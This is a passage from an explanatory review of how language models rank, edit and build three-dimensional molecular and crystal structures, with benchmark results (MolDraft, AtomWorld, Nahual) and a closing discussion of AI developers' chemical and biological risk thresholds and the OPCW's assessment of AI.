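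A 40% share for torsion means that torsion accounts for 40% of the sum of Astra's coefficients, not that Astra estimates torsional strain with 40% accuracy. The fit doesn't allow negative coefficients, so a model that ignores a term and one that gets its direction wrong can both show a share of zero. Because the method uses only the models' answers, it describes what their rankings correlate with, not what their activations represent.

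### When hydrogen bonds mislead

Semakin and colleagues grouped the 3,802 pairs by the number of hydrogen bonds within each conformer. They counted a hydrogen bond when the hydrogen was within 2.5 Å of the second oxygen or nitrogen and the angle at the hydrogen was at least 120°.

| Hydrogen bonds in the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| None in either conformer | 2,739 |
| Equal numbers, at least one each | 258 |
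| More in the stabler conformer | 715 |
| More in the less stable conformer | 90 |

When two conformers have different numbers of hydrogen bonds, the one with more is more stable 89% of the time. Many recent models ranked the 715 pairs that follow this pattern almost perfectly. They did much worse than chance on the 90 exceptions, and the models that did best on the 715 pairs tended to do worst on the exceptions. GPT-6 Astra partly departed from this trend, but its score of −0.72 still means that it ordered only about one in seven of the exceptions correctly.

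In these 90 pairs, the hydrogen bonds are real, but forming them strains the molecule, which raises its energy more than the bonds lower it. The models' explanations often identified the strain and measured its geometry, but misjudged how much energy it added. In one case, Moonshot's Kimi K3 favoured the conformer with the hydrogen bond, while Astra identified a torsional penalty and ranked that conformer as less stable.

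The scores on the exceptions look worse than they are, because the researchers chose pairs where a generally reliable rule fails. A model that could not estimate strain would do best to rank conformers by their number of hydrogen bonds. It would get 715 of the 805 pairs with different numbers of hydrogen bonds right, and all 90 exceptions wrong. A strongly negative score therefore indicates that a model estimates the competing effects badly, but not necessarily that it overrates hydrogen bonds in general. The exceptions also come from only 11 molecules. Still, GFN-FF scored close to zero on them, so an approximate method that includes all the main interactions can avoid most of the bias.

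The bias might also matter more in practice than in this test. In water, a molecule can form hydrogen bonds with the solvent, so hydrogen bonds within the molecule stabilize it less. The 89% figure is for isolated molecules, and the rule is likely to fail more often in solution. The prompt didn't specify whether the molecules were isolated or in solution.

### Success without hydrogen bonds

Hydrogen bonds cannot explain all of the models' success. Newer models also did better on the 2,739 pairs (72% of the total) without hydrogen bonds. GPT-6 Astra's score hardly changed when the researchers excluded every pair whose conformers had different numbers of hydrogen bonds, and at 0.66 it equalled GFN-FF's.

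The hydroperoxide is a more specific test because none of its 30 conformers has an internal hydrogen bond and no single interaction determines their order. A rigid double bond holds the O–H and O–O–H groups too far apart to bond. Across the 104 reliable pairs, the average differences were 1.54 kcal/mol for torsion, 1.45 for angle bending, 1.09 for van der Waals interactions and 0.97 for electrostatics.

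GPT-6 Astra scored 0.62 on this molecule, the highest of the language models. UFF also scored 0.62, MMFF94 scored 0.67 and GFN-FF scored −0.27. Astra's score is consistent with the large share of torsion in its rankings and is hard to explain by a hydrogen-bond rule. But this is one molecule, and its 104 pairs are far from independent because they come from the same 30 shapes. The result shows that a language model can sometimes weigh several small effects correctly, but not how often it does so.

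Hydrogen bonds still appear to matter indirectly. When both conformers in a pair had the same number of hydrogen bonds, GPT-5 ranked them accurately only for molecules whose explanations often mentioned hydrogen bonds. Astra and Claude Opus 5 sometimes succeeded without such mentions, but were consistently accurate only when the mentions were frequent. The number of hydrogen bonds can't distinguish the conformers in these pairs, so frequent mentions may indicate molecules in which other electrostatic effects dominate. Polar groups attract and repel one another even when their positions don't meet the definition of a hydrogen bond.

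### Checks for memorisation

Because GEOM is public, the models may have seen its conformers and energies during training. Semakin and colleagues took three precautions against this:

1. They rotated every conformer at random, so a model could not match the text of the prompt to a file it had seen.
2. They gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, one conformer from each of the 25 GEOM molecules and asked for its energy relative to the most stable conformer. The prompt encouraged the models to recognise the molecule and recall the data. Their estimates were inaccurate and had little relation to how well they ranked conformers.
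3. They added the two molecules without public conformers.

Together, these checks make it unlikely that the models recalled the energies from memory. The recall test is the weakest of the three because the models had to give a number without writing out any reasoning. A model might also have memorised which shapes of a familiar molecule are stable without memorising their energies, and the researchers kept the atoms in their original order, which could help it recognise the molecule. Astra's success with the hydroperoxide is better evidence because there was no published ranking to memorise.

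### Chemists' concepts or difficult arithmetic

Semakin and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the concepts chemists use to discuss molecules, but not accurate physics. Chemists write a great deal about hydrogen bonds and often state their strength, but they find the strain spread across a twisted ring harder to quantify. In this view, the models got both the knowledge and its gaps from what chemists write. The researchers compare this to linguistic relativity, the idea that a person's language shapes how they think.

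The first part of the conclusion fits the evidence well, at least for most of the models. The explanation in terms of language is less certain, because hydrogen bonds are also much easier to calculate. One of the test molecules, 3-methylhexane-1,4-diol, has 25 atoms and two O–H groups. To look for hydrogen bonds, a model needs to check two hydrogen–oxygen distances per conformer, plus an angle if either is short. To calculate the van der Waals energy, it would have to consider every pair of atoms at least three bonds apart. Of the 300 pairs, 24 are one bond apart and 44 are two bonds apart, which leaves 232. For all 30 conformers, that makes 6,960 distances, compared with 60 for the hydrogen bonds.

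A model that understood both effects equally well might therefore still rely on hydrogen bonds, because it can't do thousands of calculations accurately in writing. The amount of written work seems to matter. Across the 17 models with complete cost records, spending explained 82% of the variance in scores on pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds. Qwen 3.8 27B wrote about four times as much recorded reasoning as Qwen 3.6 27B, which is the same size, and scored 0.31 overall compared with 0.12. These are only correlations, since the models also differ in training and the providers charge different prices.

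Researchers could separate the two possibilities by adding the torsion angles and close contacts to the prompt. If the models then ranked strained conformers correctly, the obstacle was arithmetic. If they still favoured conformers with hydrogen bonds, they lacked a good estimate of how much strain raises the energy. In some explanations, the models measured the strain correctly but misjudged its effect on the energy, which supports the second possibility, though Semakin and colleagues present only a few of these explanations in detail. To show that the wording of the chemical literature caused the bias, researchers would need to change the training text and see whether the rankings changed.

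Semakin and colleagues also say that even the best models lack accurate internal representations of the interactions within molecules, but their experiment can't establish this because they didn't examine any activations. A good ranking doesn't prove that a model represents the shape internally, either. The models could write out distances and angles before answering, and may have done much of the calculation in text. That would also fit Edamadaka and colleagues' finding that embeddings from raw coordinates were close to noise, since they took those embeddings before the models had written anything.

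The study gives no direct evidence on whether models infer shape from SMILES strings, because the prompt supplied the geometry. A model could rank the conformers well and still be unable to predict from the string alone which shapes the molecule is most likely to take. A model that can build a valid shape also can't necessarily judge one. *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) accepts any conformer of the right molecule, whatever its energy. The ranking task doesn't test handedness either, since mirror-image conformers have equal energies.

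In a version of the test that started from strings, a model would predict something about a molecule's stable shapes, such as whether two distant groups usually touch, before being given any coordinates. The researchers could then compare its answers with those of a simple predictor that uses the bond graph.

### Editing crystal structures

*AtomWorld* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can edit the atomic positions in a crystal, which requires different skills from judging a shape. The model receives an instruction and a Crystallographic Information File, which describes the small block of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal. It has to return the edited file. The ten kinds of edit include removing an atom, moving an atom, inserting one between two others, and rotating all the atoms near a chosen centre.

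Models generally did well at adding or removing atoms and badly at rotation. DeepSeek's chat model removed the right atom in 84% of cases and inserted one correctly in 45.6%, but it succeeded at only 6.8% of rotations.

To test whether the file format caused the errors, Lv and colleagues repeated some of the edits using only two points in space. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average error of 0.005 Å when inserting a new point, but about 16 Å when rotating. One of the two points was the centre of rotation, so the model only had to calculate the new position of the other.

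The calculation has several steps. For example, to turn the point (3, 1, 0) by 130° about a vertical axis through (1, 1, 0), a model has to:

1. subtract the centre, which gives (2, 0, 0);
2. rotate the result, which gives (2 cos 130°, 2 sin 130°, 0), or about (−1.29, 1.53, 0);
3. add the centre back, which gives (−0.29, 2.53, 0).

Shifting a point needs only one addition. In their written reasoning, the models approached the edits through explicit algebra of this kind, and they often set up a rotation correctly but didn't apply it consistently. Changing one conformer into another means rotating part of the molecule about a bond, so a model could recognise that a conformer is strained and still be unable to write the coordinates of a better one.

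Some failures came from the wording of the instructions. When Lv and colleagues asked models to "swap atoms", some reordered the text instead of changing the atoms' positions. Asking them to swap the atoms' "spatial positions" raised DeepSeek's success rate from 22% to 64% and Qwen3 32B's from 50% to 98%. Three experts in materials modelling understood the original wording without difficulty. Success also fell as the number of atoms grew, and in one insertion test all three models failed every time with more than 200 atoms.

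When DeepSeek's model could search the documentation of a crystallography library and write programs with it, its success rate rose to 83% for insertion but only to 18% for rotation. In a later *AtomWorld* poster, Lv, Chen and colleagues report that coding tools and field-specific instructions still don't reliably make agents good at modelling structures. Their examples of errors include overlapping atoms and wrongly stacked layers.

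In newer results, models do better when software handles more of the geometry. *LATHE* (Zheng, Jia and Fung, 2026) compared three ways of making requested changes to crystals, such as setting a bond length or angle. GPT-4o, an older model, wrote the new file directly and succeeded in 18 of 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own programs and succeeded in 29. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, translated each request into settings for a program that adjusts the atoms until they meet the targets, and succeeded in 87.5% of 200 runs.

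The three methods used different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software. In 24 of the third method's 25 failures, GPT-5.4-nano had interpreted the request and set up the calculation correctly, but the program then failed to satisfy all the constraints at once. This method requires the language model to determine what the geometry should be, but not to calculate the coordinates.

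## Building three-dimensional structures

In the ranking task, the prompt supplies the geometry. A model that has to write a molecule's coordinates needs another source, and how to interpret its success depends on that source. If the model works unaided, the geometry comes from its ordinary training. Researchers can also fine-tune the model on coordinates first, or let it run chemistry software that places the atoms. Language models do badly unaided and much better with fine-tuning or software.

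### Coordinate files as text

Flam-Shepherd and Aspuru-Guzik trained their 2023 model on coordinate files and compared two ways of splitting the text into tokens. In one, every character was a token, so the model wrote −1.98 as five tokens. In the other, −1.98 was a single token and each atom took four tokens, one for the element and three for its position. Valid molecules made up 90.1% of the output with character tokens and 98.5% with whole-coordinate tokens.

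A drawback of using one token for each whole coordinate is that the tokens for −1.98 and −1.97 start out as unrelated as any two words. The model has to learn from examples that they mark nearly the same place, and it evidently can. The same approach also worked for crystals and for fragments of protein binding sites with 200 to 250 atoms.

That model chose which molecules to write. Predicting the shape of a given molecule is harder, because the model cannot limit itself to structures it writes well. *Towards Molecular Conformer Generation with Language Models* describes text-only models, with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on SMILES strings followed by raw coordinates. They performed slightly worse than the best diffusion models, which start from random atomic positions and remove the noise step by step. The text-only models improved predictably with more parameters and more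 data.

### Frontier models without help

Cavanagh, Arnold and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied models with and without fine-tuning in *How Well Can Frontier Large Language Models Generate Structures?* (2026). According to a summary by Xu and colleagues, frontier models without fine-tuning wrote poor geometries from string inputs and seldom returned the right number of atoms.

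The second failure makes the first harder to interpret. The string `CCCC` shows butane's four carbon atoms but leaves out its ten hydrogens. If a model writes 13 atoms instead of 14, its output can't be scored as a conformer of butane, however good the bond angles are. Some of the weakness is therefore in counting atoms rather than in geometry. Supplying a full list of atoms in the prompt would separate the two problems.

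The Berkeley study appeared in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, which ranked conformers much better than earlier models did and may also be better at writing coordinates unaided. *Do Language Models Dream of Binding Molecules?*, another benchmark from that July, tested general-purpose models on generating three-dimensional molecules that fit a protein and meet several spatial requirements at once. The models did worse than specialised methods but could handle more than one requirement at a time.

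*Chem3DLLM* (2025) attributes such failures partly to a mismatch between continuous positions and discrete tokens. This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary language model with the same kind of tokens does well after training on coordinates.

### Fine-tuning a Llama model

Cavanagh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta. They made two versions, one that writes Cartesian coordinates (x, y and z for each atom) and one that writes a Z-matrix, which gives bond lengths, angles and torsions instead. Featherless' *Llama 3.1 8B GeomLlama xyz* (2026), a page from a company that hosts models, gives the recipe for the Cartesian version:

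1. Pair SMILES strings with conformers from two parts of the GEOM collection, one of small molecules and one of drug-like molecules.
2. Mix in general instructions and answers, so that the model keeps its language abilities.
3. Train by low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction, W′ = W + (α/r)BA. B and A are thin matrices of rank r, here 32, and α is 16.
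4. Sample several answers for one SMILES string to obtain a set of conformers.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the correction has 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers to learn, about 1.6% of the original.

Cavanagh and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models predicted stable structures and varied sets of conformers more accurately than specialised deep learning models, and kept nearly all of their language ability. Xu and colleagues describe the same results more cautiously, as competitive with specialised models. Either way, a general-purpose language model can learn to produce a plausible shape from a SMILES string without changing its architecture.

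Across a whole network, corrections like this one can contain tens of millions of numbers, enough for a model to learn a great deal from a large set of conformers. The correction's small size therefore doesn't show that Llama already represented molecular geometry and only had to learn the file format. Researchers could test this more fairly by giving the same fine-tuning to an untrained network of the same design and comparing how many examples it and Llama need. They could also probe Llama's activations for torsion angles before and after fine-tuning. If the probe succeeded only afterwards, Llama would have learned the geometry from the coordinates used in fine-tuning.

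### Why a Z-matrix suits a language model

A Z-matrix places each atom relative to atoms already on the list. The first atom needs no numbers. The second needs a distance, the third a distance and an angle, and every later atom a distance, an angle and a torsion. The table shows the Z-matrix for the four carbons of butane in the stretched (anti) shape, using the bond length of 1.53 Å and angle of 112° from earlier. The last two columns give Cartesian positions in ångströms for the same shape in two orientations.

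| Carbon | Z-matrix line | Position | Position after a 30° turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `C` | (−0.57, 1.42, 0) | (−1.21, 0.94, 0) |
| 2 | `C 1 1.53` | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | `C 2 1.53 1 112` | (1.53, 0, 0) | (1.33, 0.77, 0) |
| 4 | `C 3 1.53 2 112 1 180` | (2.10, −1.42, 0) | (2.53, −0.18, 0) |

The last line places carbon 4 at 1.53 Å from carbon 3, with an angle of 112° to carbon 2 and a torsion of 180° relative to carbon 1.

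Rotating the molecule changes the coordinates of every carbon except the one at the centre of rotation, but not the Z-matrix. A model that writes Cartesian coordinates therefore has to learn that countless lists describe the same shape. Changing the shape is also simpler in a Z-matrix. Converting butane to a gauche conformer means changing one dihedral angle from 180° to 60°. In Cartesian form, carbon 4 needs new coordinates, (2.10, 0.71, 1.23), and in a longer chain so would every atom after it.

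The numbers in a Z-matrix also repeat across molecules. Most carbon-carbon single bonds are close to 1.53 Å long, so a model can learn the usual value as it learns a common phrase. Cavanagh and colleagues found that Cartesian coordinates performed adequately but Z-matrices gave the model "a better grammar".

Conventional software benefits from a similar choice of coordinates. *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026) compared programs that relax a molecule to an energy minimum, using 673 dipeptides (pairs of linked amino acids). Two programs that used a form of internal coordinates reached the reference minimum for 95.8% and 95.4% of the molecules, compared with 23.3% for a standard method in Cartesian coordinates. The programs also differ in other ways, so the coordinates may not explain the whole gap.

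In a Z-matrix, a 5° error in one angle rotates everything attached beyond it, moving an atom 10 Å away by almost 0.9 Å. Rings are also awkward because the Z-matrix omits the bond that closes them. For the six carbons of cyclohexane, it contains five bond lengths, and the sixth is right only if all the other numbers are consistent.

Writing a correct Z-matrix also requires less spatial calculation than it might appear to. A separate program converts the list into positions, so the model doesn't have to perform the rotations that Lv and colleagues found so difficult for language models. It can fill in the lengths and angles from the types of atoms and bonds. Only the torsions require information about which shapes a flexible molecule tends to take, so accuracy on torsions is the most informative measure.

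In a Z-matrix, the signs of the torsion angles determine handedness. For alanine, one can place the methyl group and the hydrogen at torsions of about +120° and −120° from the carboxyl group, viewed along the bond to nitrogen, and swapping the two signs gives the mirror image. To choose the correct signs, a model that reads SMILES must combine the chiral token with the order of the neighbours, the same parity problem as in translation.

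### MolDraft

Xu and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested models that can use software. Their benchmark, MolDraft (December 2026), contains 300 structural drawings, 201 of which show molecules that contain a metal. A model receives only the drawing, with no name, formula or SMILES string, and has to save a file with the position of every atom, including the hydrogens that chemists leave out of drawings.

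Each of nine models worked with the same four tools. One displayed the drawing, and another ran commands and programs in a sandbox without internet access. A third displayed the structure built so far from any angle. The fourth relaxed a structure with GFN2-xTB, a fast approximate method from quantum chemistry. A separate program then checked the saved file in four steps:

1. It counted the atoms of each element.
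2. It used GFN2-xTB to estimate the bond order between every pair of atoms, and looked for a way to match the structure to the reference with no bonds lost or added.
3. It compared stereochemistry. At a tetrahedral stereocentre, it computed the signed volume of the four neighbours, which must have the same sign as in the reference. A centre that had become almost flat also failed.
4. It compared the angles between the groups around each metal atom and some other atoms with unusual bonding. The root-mean-square difference could be at most 20°, and no single angle could differ by more than 60°.

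The program checked the structures without relaxing them first, so it could not correct a bad geometry. It accepted any conformer that passed.

The table gives the percentage of molecules that each model built correctly. "Curated" structures cover particular arrangements of groups around an atom, such as octahedral ones, and "literature" structures come from 39 publications. The last column gives the percentage of returned files that contained the right atoms, whatever their positions.

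| Model | All | Curated | Natural products | Literature | Right atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 82.5 | 97.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.7 | 84.7 | 85.7 | 77.2 | 95.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.0 | 67.8 | 84.3 | 56.1 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.7 | 67.8 | 87.1 | 52.6 | 90.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0 | 67.8 | 67.1 | 54.4 | 88.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 52.3 | 69.5 | 55.7 | 45.0 | 74.0 |
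| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0 | 76.3 | 67.1 | 33.9 | 79.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 52.9 | 42.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26.3 | 49.2 | 34.3 | 15.2 | 54.5 |

Of the 300 molecules, 30 were built by all nine models. The success rate fell as molecules got larger, mainly above about 80 atoms. The average across models was 68.7% for molecules with 18 to 51 atoms and 42.8% for those with 108 to 202. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 94.9% to 75.8% between the same two groups.

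Literature structures were the hardest group for every model. Most contain a metal (156 of 171), but they are also larger than the natural products, with a median of 46 heavy atoms compared with 28, and follow more varied drawing conventions. The benchmark is too small to separate these causes. The number of groups around the metal had no consistent effect. Complexes with five groups were the hardest, averaging 35.6%, compared with 56.4% for those with four and 52.4% for those with six.

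Wrong atoms caused 62% of GPT-6 Luna's failures and 20% of GPT-6 Astra's. The instructions may have contributed to these errors, because they asked for "all explicit hydrogens", which a model could take to exclude hydrogens that a drawing omits. Of GPT-6 Astra's 45 failures, 21 were in the angles around a metal or similar atom and nine were in stereochemistry.

Memorised coordinates are unlikely to explain the successes, because none of the 2,700 attempts produced a file that matched the reference to four decimal places.

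### How much of the geometry comes from software

A language model can pass MolDraft without representing any bond lengths. For an organic molecule, it can read the atoms, bonds and wedges from the drawing and give them to RDKit, which generates the coordinates. GFN2-xTB can then correct the distances and angles. The model supplies the constitution and configuration, which a SMILES string can also encode, and the software supplies the conformation. The score therefore measures how well the whole system reads a drawing and builds a molecule, and is only indirect evidence of what the language model represents internally.

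The scores fit this division of labour. On natural products, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the two Claude Opus models scored within five points of one another. On literature structures, their scores ranged from 52.6% to 82.5%. SMILES and the usual conversion tools suit organic molecules much better than metal complexes, so a model working on a complex may have to plan more of the geometry itself. Differences in size and drawing style could also explain the pattern. Records of each session would help distinguish these explanations because they show which program placed the atoms.

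The division of labour can fail, as it did when GPT-6.1 Sol tried to build malayamycin A, a natural product with six stereocentres. Seven of the nine models built this molecule correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote one script that built it atom by atom in RDKit and marked the wedges as bond directions. The script recorded the configuration at four stereocentres but missed two bold bonds that set the other two.

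The script generated all four stereoisomers that the missing information allowed, made up to 50 conformers of each and kept the lowest-energy conformer under the MMFF force field. The chosen isomer had the right atoms and bonds but the wrong configuration at one stereocentre. It was 1.9 kcal/mol more stable than the isomer in the drawing.

The drawing specifies one stereoisomer, whether or not another is more stable, so energy cannot determine which one is correct. GPT-6.1 Sol's script chose the configuration using a rule meant for choosing between conformers. GPT-6 Astra treated the bold bonds as pointing towards the viewer and set all six stereocentres correctly.

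Xu and colleagues also ran GPT-6.1 Sol with only two tools, one that displays the drawing and one that runs programs. Its success rate fell from 80.7% with four tools to 78.0% with two. The model built 219 of the molecules in both runs, 23 only with four tools, and 15 only with two. If the extra tools made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 15 would occur about a quarter of the time.

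In this comparison, the model lost a convenient way to view and relax structures, but it could still write and run programs with everything installed in the sandbox. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well the model builds molecules without software. A stricter test would first remove the chemistry libraries but keep the programming language, then remove the ability to run programs. The drop in performance at each step would indicate how much of the geometry the software had supplied.

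### Nahual and continuous positions

Cheng, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Nahual*, took another approach in November 2026 and changed the language model so that it handles positions as continuous numbers. In Nahual, each token has two parts, a symbol a and a position x. For a word, x is zero. For an atom, a is the element and x its three coordinates. The model assigns a sequence s the probability

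p(s) = Π p(aᵢ₊₁ | a₁…aᵢ, x₁…xᵢ) × p(xᵢ₊₁ | a₁…aᵢ₊₁, x₁…xᵢ).

The model first chooses the next token based on everything written so far. If the token is an atom, a second part of the network starts from a random position and refines it over 50 steps, using the text and the positions of all earlier atoms. The finished position then becomes part of the context for the next token. Each atom takes one token, instead of the four in Flam-Shepherd and Aspuru-Guzik's better version.

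Nahual has about 1.6 billion parameters and starts from the weights of Qwen3-0.6B. Cheng and colleagues trained it on twelve tasks at once, including predicting crystal structures and building lanthanide complexes. They hypothesize that the language training gives it a head start.

On conformers of drug-like molecules, Nahual achieved a median recall coverage of 95.4%, and DMT-L, a specialised model, scored 92.3%. *AtomSteer* (2026) defines recall coverage as the share of a molecule's reference conformers that have at least one generated conformer within 0.75 Å. The distance is the root-mean-square deviation over the heavy atoms, and evaluators commonly generate two conformers for every reference one. A model with high coverage finds nearly all the known shapes but may also generate many bad ones, which a separate precision score would reveal.

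Coverage is also a weak check on handedness. Suppose a model inverts one stereocentre by swapping a hydrogen and a methyl group. The methyl carbon ends up about 2.5 Å from its correct position, and the other heavy atoms can stay in place. In a molecule with 25 heavy atoms, the root-mean-square deviation is 2.5/√25 = 0.5 Å, so the wrong stereoisomer still counts as a match. Researchers would need a check like MolDraft's to rule out such errors.

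DMT-L comes from *NExT-Mol* (2025), which joins a language model that writes molecular strings to a diffusion model that predicts the molecules' conformers. Transferring what the language model learned to the diffusion model was one of the changes that improved the system. The language model therefore appears to contain information that helps predict shape, but this could be information about the bond graph rather than about three-dimensional structure. A control could give the diffusion model a fingerprint of the molecule's substructures in place of what the language model learned.

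Cheng and colleagues also compared Nahual with GPT-5.4 on QM9 properties. The table gives average errors, so lower is better.

| Property | GPT-5.4 | Nahual | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarizability (Bohr³) | 4.473 | 0.523 | 88% |
| Heat capacity (cal/mol·K) | 2.129 | 0.245 | 88% |
| LUMO energy (meV) | 992 | 136 | 86% |
| HOMO-LUMO gap (meV) | 836 | 165 | 80% |
| HOMO energy (meV) | 384 | 126 | 67% |
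| Dipole moment (debye) | 0.611 | 0.459 | 25% |

The comparison is uneven because Nahual trained on QM9, while GPT-5.4 saw three worked examples in its prompt. The results show how much a small model gains from training on a task, but not whether the gain comes from geometry. Steier's figures suggest that much of the gain may not come from geometry. Composition accounts for most of the variance in polarizability, less in the gap and least in the dipole moment, and Nahual's advantage shrinks in the same order. Testing Nahual on the same molecules with scrambled positions would show directly whether its advantage depends on geometry.

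### Is equivariance necessary?

Nahual has no built-in equivariance, so its design doesn't guarantee that its output rotates with the molecule. It also processes atoms in sequence, so their order can affect its answer, unlike in many specialised models. Cheng and colleagues accept the resulting loss of data efficiency in exchange for a model that can handle any mixture of text and atoms.

Such a model has to learn from examples that the same molecule can be written in many ways. Covering all orientations of a molecule at intervals of about 10° takes around 15,000 copies, and the 14 atoms of butane can be listed in about 87 billion orders. No model needs to see them all, because networks generalise between similar inputs. Researchers also make this easier by rotating molecules at random and choosing sensible atom orders. Cheng and colleagues kept each dataset's own atom order where it tended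 to place neighbouring atoms together, and added other orders where it didn't.

*ZATOM-1* (Morehead, Cretu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that a model can learn these symmetries. Its network is a standard transformer that receives molecules as Cartesian coordinates in random orientations. It matched or beat specialised models at generating molecules and at predicting several QM9 properties at once. For crystals, though, the network uses coordinates relative to the repeating cell. These stay the same when the crystal rotates, so the network doesn't need to learn rotations, much as a Z-matrix removes that need for molecules.

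These results show that a model can generate good molecular geometry without being equivariant, but not how much equivariance helps when data are scarce or the property depends on direction. Nahual predicted transition states, the arrangements of atoms at the top of a reaction's energy barrier, with a typical error of 0.197 Å. That is close to the 0.221 Å of TSDiff, a specialised model, but larger than the errors of two other specialised models, OA-ReactDiff and React-OT, which are equivariant. Equivariant networks trained specifically on QM9 also did better than Nahual, with published errors several times smaller. In both comparisons, the models differ in much more than equivariance.

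A language model can also be paired with a network that handles direction. In *Large Language-Geometry Model* (Li and colleagues, 2025), an equivariant encoder and adapter process all directional information, and the language model receives only features that don't change under rotation. The combined system outperformed earlier methods at simulating molecular motion and designing antibodies. This isn't evidence that the language model represents shape, because the design assigns that task to other components.

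Researchers could test whether equivariance only reduces the amount of data needed by training two versions of one network, with and without it, on datasets of increasing size. If that is its only benefit, the gap in accuracy should close as the datasets grow. If a gap remained, particularly for properties such as the dipole moment, random rotations would not be a full substitute for equivariance.

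## Forecasting dangerous chemistry capabilities and choosing evaluations

A language model that writes poor coordinates on its own may build most molecules correctly once it can run chemistry software. Forecasters must therefore decide whether to test a model with or without such software, and how much they can learn about danger from a test of molecular shape. AI developers make similar judgements before a major release. They define their published thresholds by how much a model would help someone cause harm, without mentioning molecular geometry.

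### Developers' thresholds

Developers use "uplift" to mean the help a model gives a person beyond what they could manage without it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition of OpenAI's High level. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes how Anthropic applies its two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a lower "tracked" level and a higher "critical" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

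| Level | Whom the model would help | What it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Creating, obtaining and deploying known weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Expert researchers | Work that the model could take over or speed up considerably |
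| Google, tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm |
| Google, critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Causing additional expected harm on a severe scale |

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the next level, Critical, needs safeguards even during development. In a separate May 2026 document on legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

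ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first product that OpenAI classified as High in this domain, according to Fortune (2025). The system card, *ChatGPT agent*, describes the classification as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Notebookcheck reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is also classified as High, not Critical.

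Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability.

These classifications are of little use for judging a model's chemistry abilities, because every level in the table also covers biology and a model can reach any of them through its biological abilities alone. Two models at the same level may also differ greatly in how well they handle molecules.

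Google describes its assessment process in the most detail:

1. It identifies the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, and sets the critical level at the minimum capabilities a model would need.
2. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, it runs "early warning evaluations" based on those scenarios. Testers try to give the model suitable scaffolding (software built around it), extra computing power while it answers, and other aids that users are likely to have.
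3. If the results reach an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response.
4. It then judges the risk that remains after safeguards. This judgement can take into account what other publicly available models can already do.

Whether a capability counts as uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. RDKit and the MMFF94 force field are older than 2021 and don't use generative AI, so accurate coordinates from such software don't count as uplift in themselves under either baseline. A model adds uplift only by enabling people to do things they couldn't have done with the software alone.

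### Whether the tests require spatial reasoning

Most of the tests that developers name concern biology. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports uplift trials, probing by experts, virology tasks, and questions on biological research and computation. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous uplift, and released it with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes the virology test VCT among the CB-1 evaluations. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 knew of no automated CB-2 test introduced more recently than an RNA design task from May 2026. They encourage Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, expand the tests run by people, and commission independent risk assessments.

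None of these tests isolates the geometry of small molecules, though some may draw on spatial reasoning. For example, an RNA molecule's function often depends on how it folds, but a model might design good sequences from patterns in other sequences without representing the fold. Chemistry questions could involve shape in a similar way, and an overall score wouldn't show it.

A developer could test whether a lack of spatial information is limiting a model by labelling each question with the skills experts think it requires, then rerunning the questions with the relevant shape information in the prompt. If scores rose only on the questions labelled as spatial, the lack of information had been limiting the model. If they didn't rise, the model already had the information, couldn't use it or didn't need it.

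The emphasis on biology partly reflects the threat that developers consider most serious. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus around uplift to non-experts through specialised knowledge and troubleshooting. The Forum, an industry body, also considers thresholds that directly set an unacceptable level of risk, combining likelihood and severity. Risk is the quantity that matters, but developers can't yet estimate it reliably. Capability tests substitute for that estimate, and a test of molecular geometry would substitute for part of a capability test.

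### The OPCW's assessment of AI

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. In 2025 its Director-General called for "close and continuous examination" of disruptive technologies, and noted that AI was helping to reshape organic chemistry (OPCW (2025)). A working group of 15 experts studied AI throughout 2025 and published its findings in March 2026 as OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

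The group concludes that people could misuse AI tools to reduce the expertise and time that harmful work requires, and cites a published demonstration that researchers could redirect drug-discovery software towards harmful ends. Practical know-how has historically been a major barrier to misuse, along with access to materials, equipment and supply chains. The group expects AI and laboratory automation to weaken the know-how barrier in particular, and warns that monitoring purchases may give inspectors only a partial picture.

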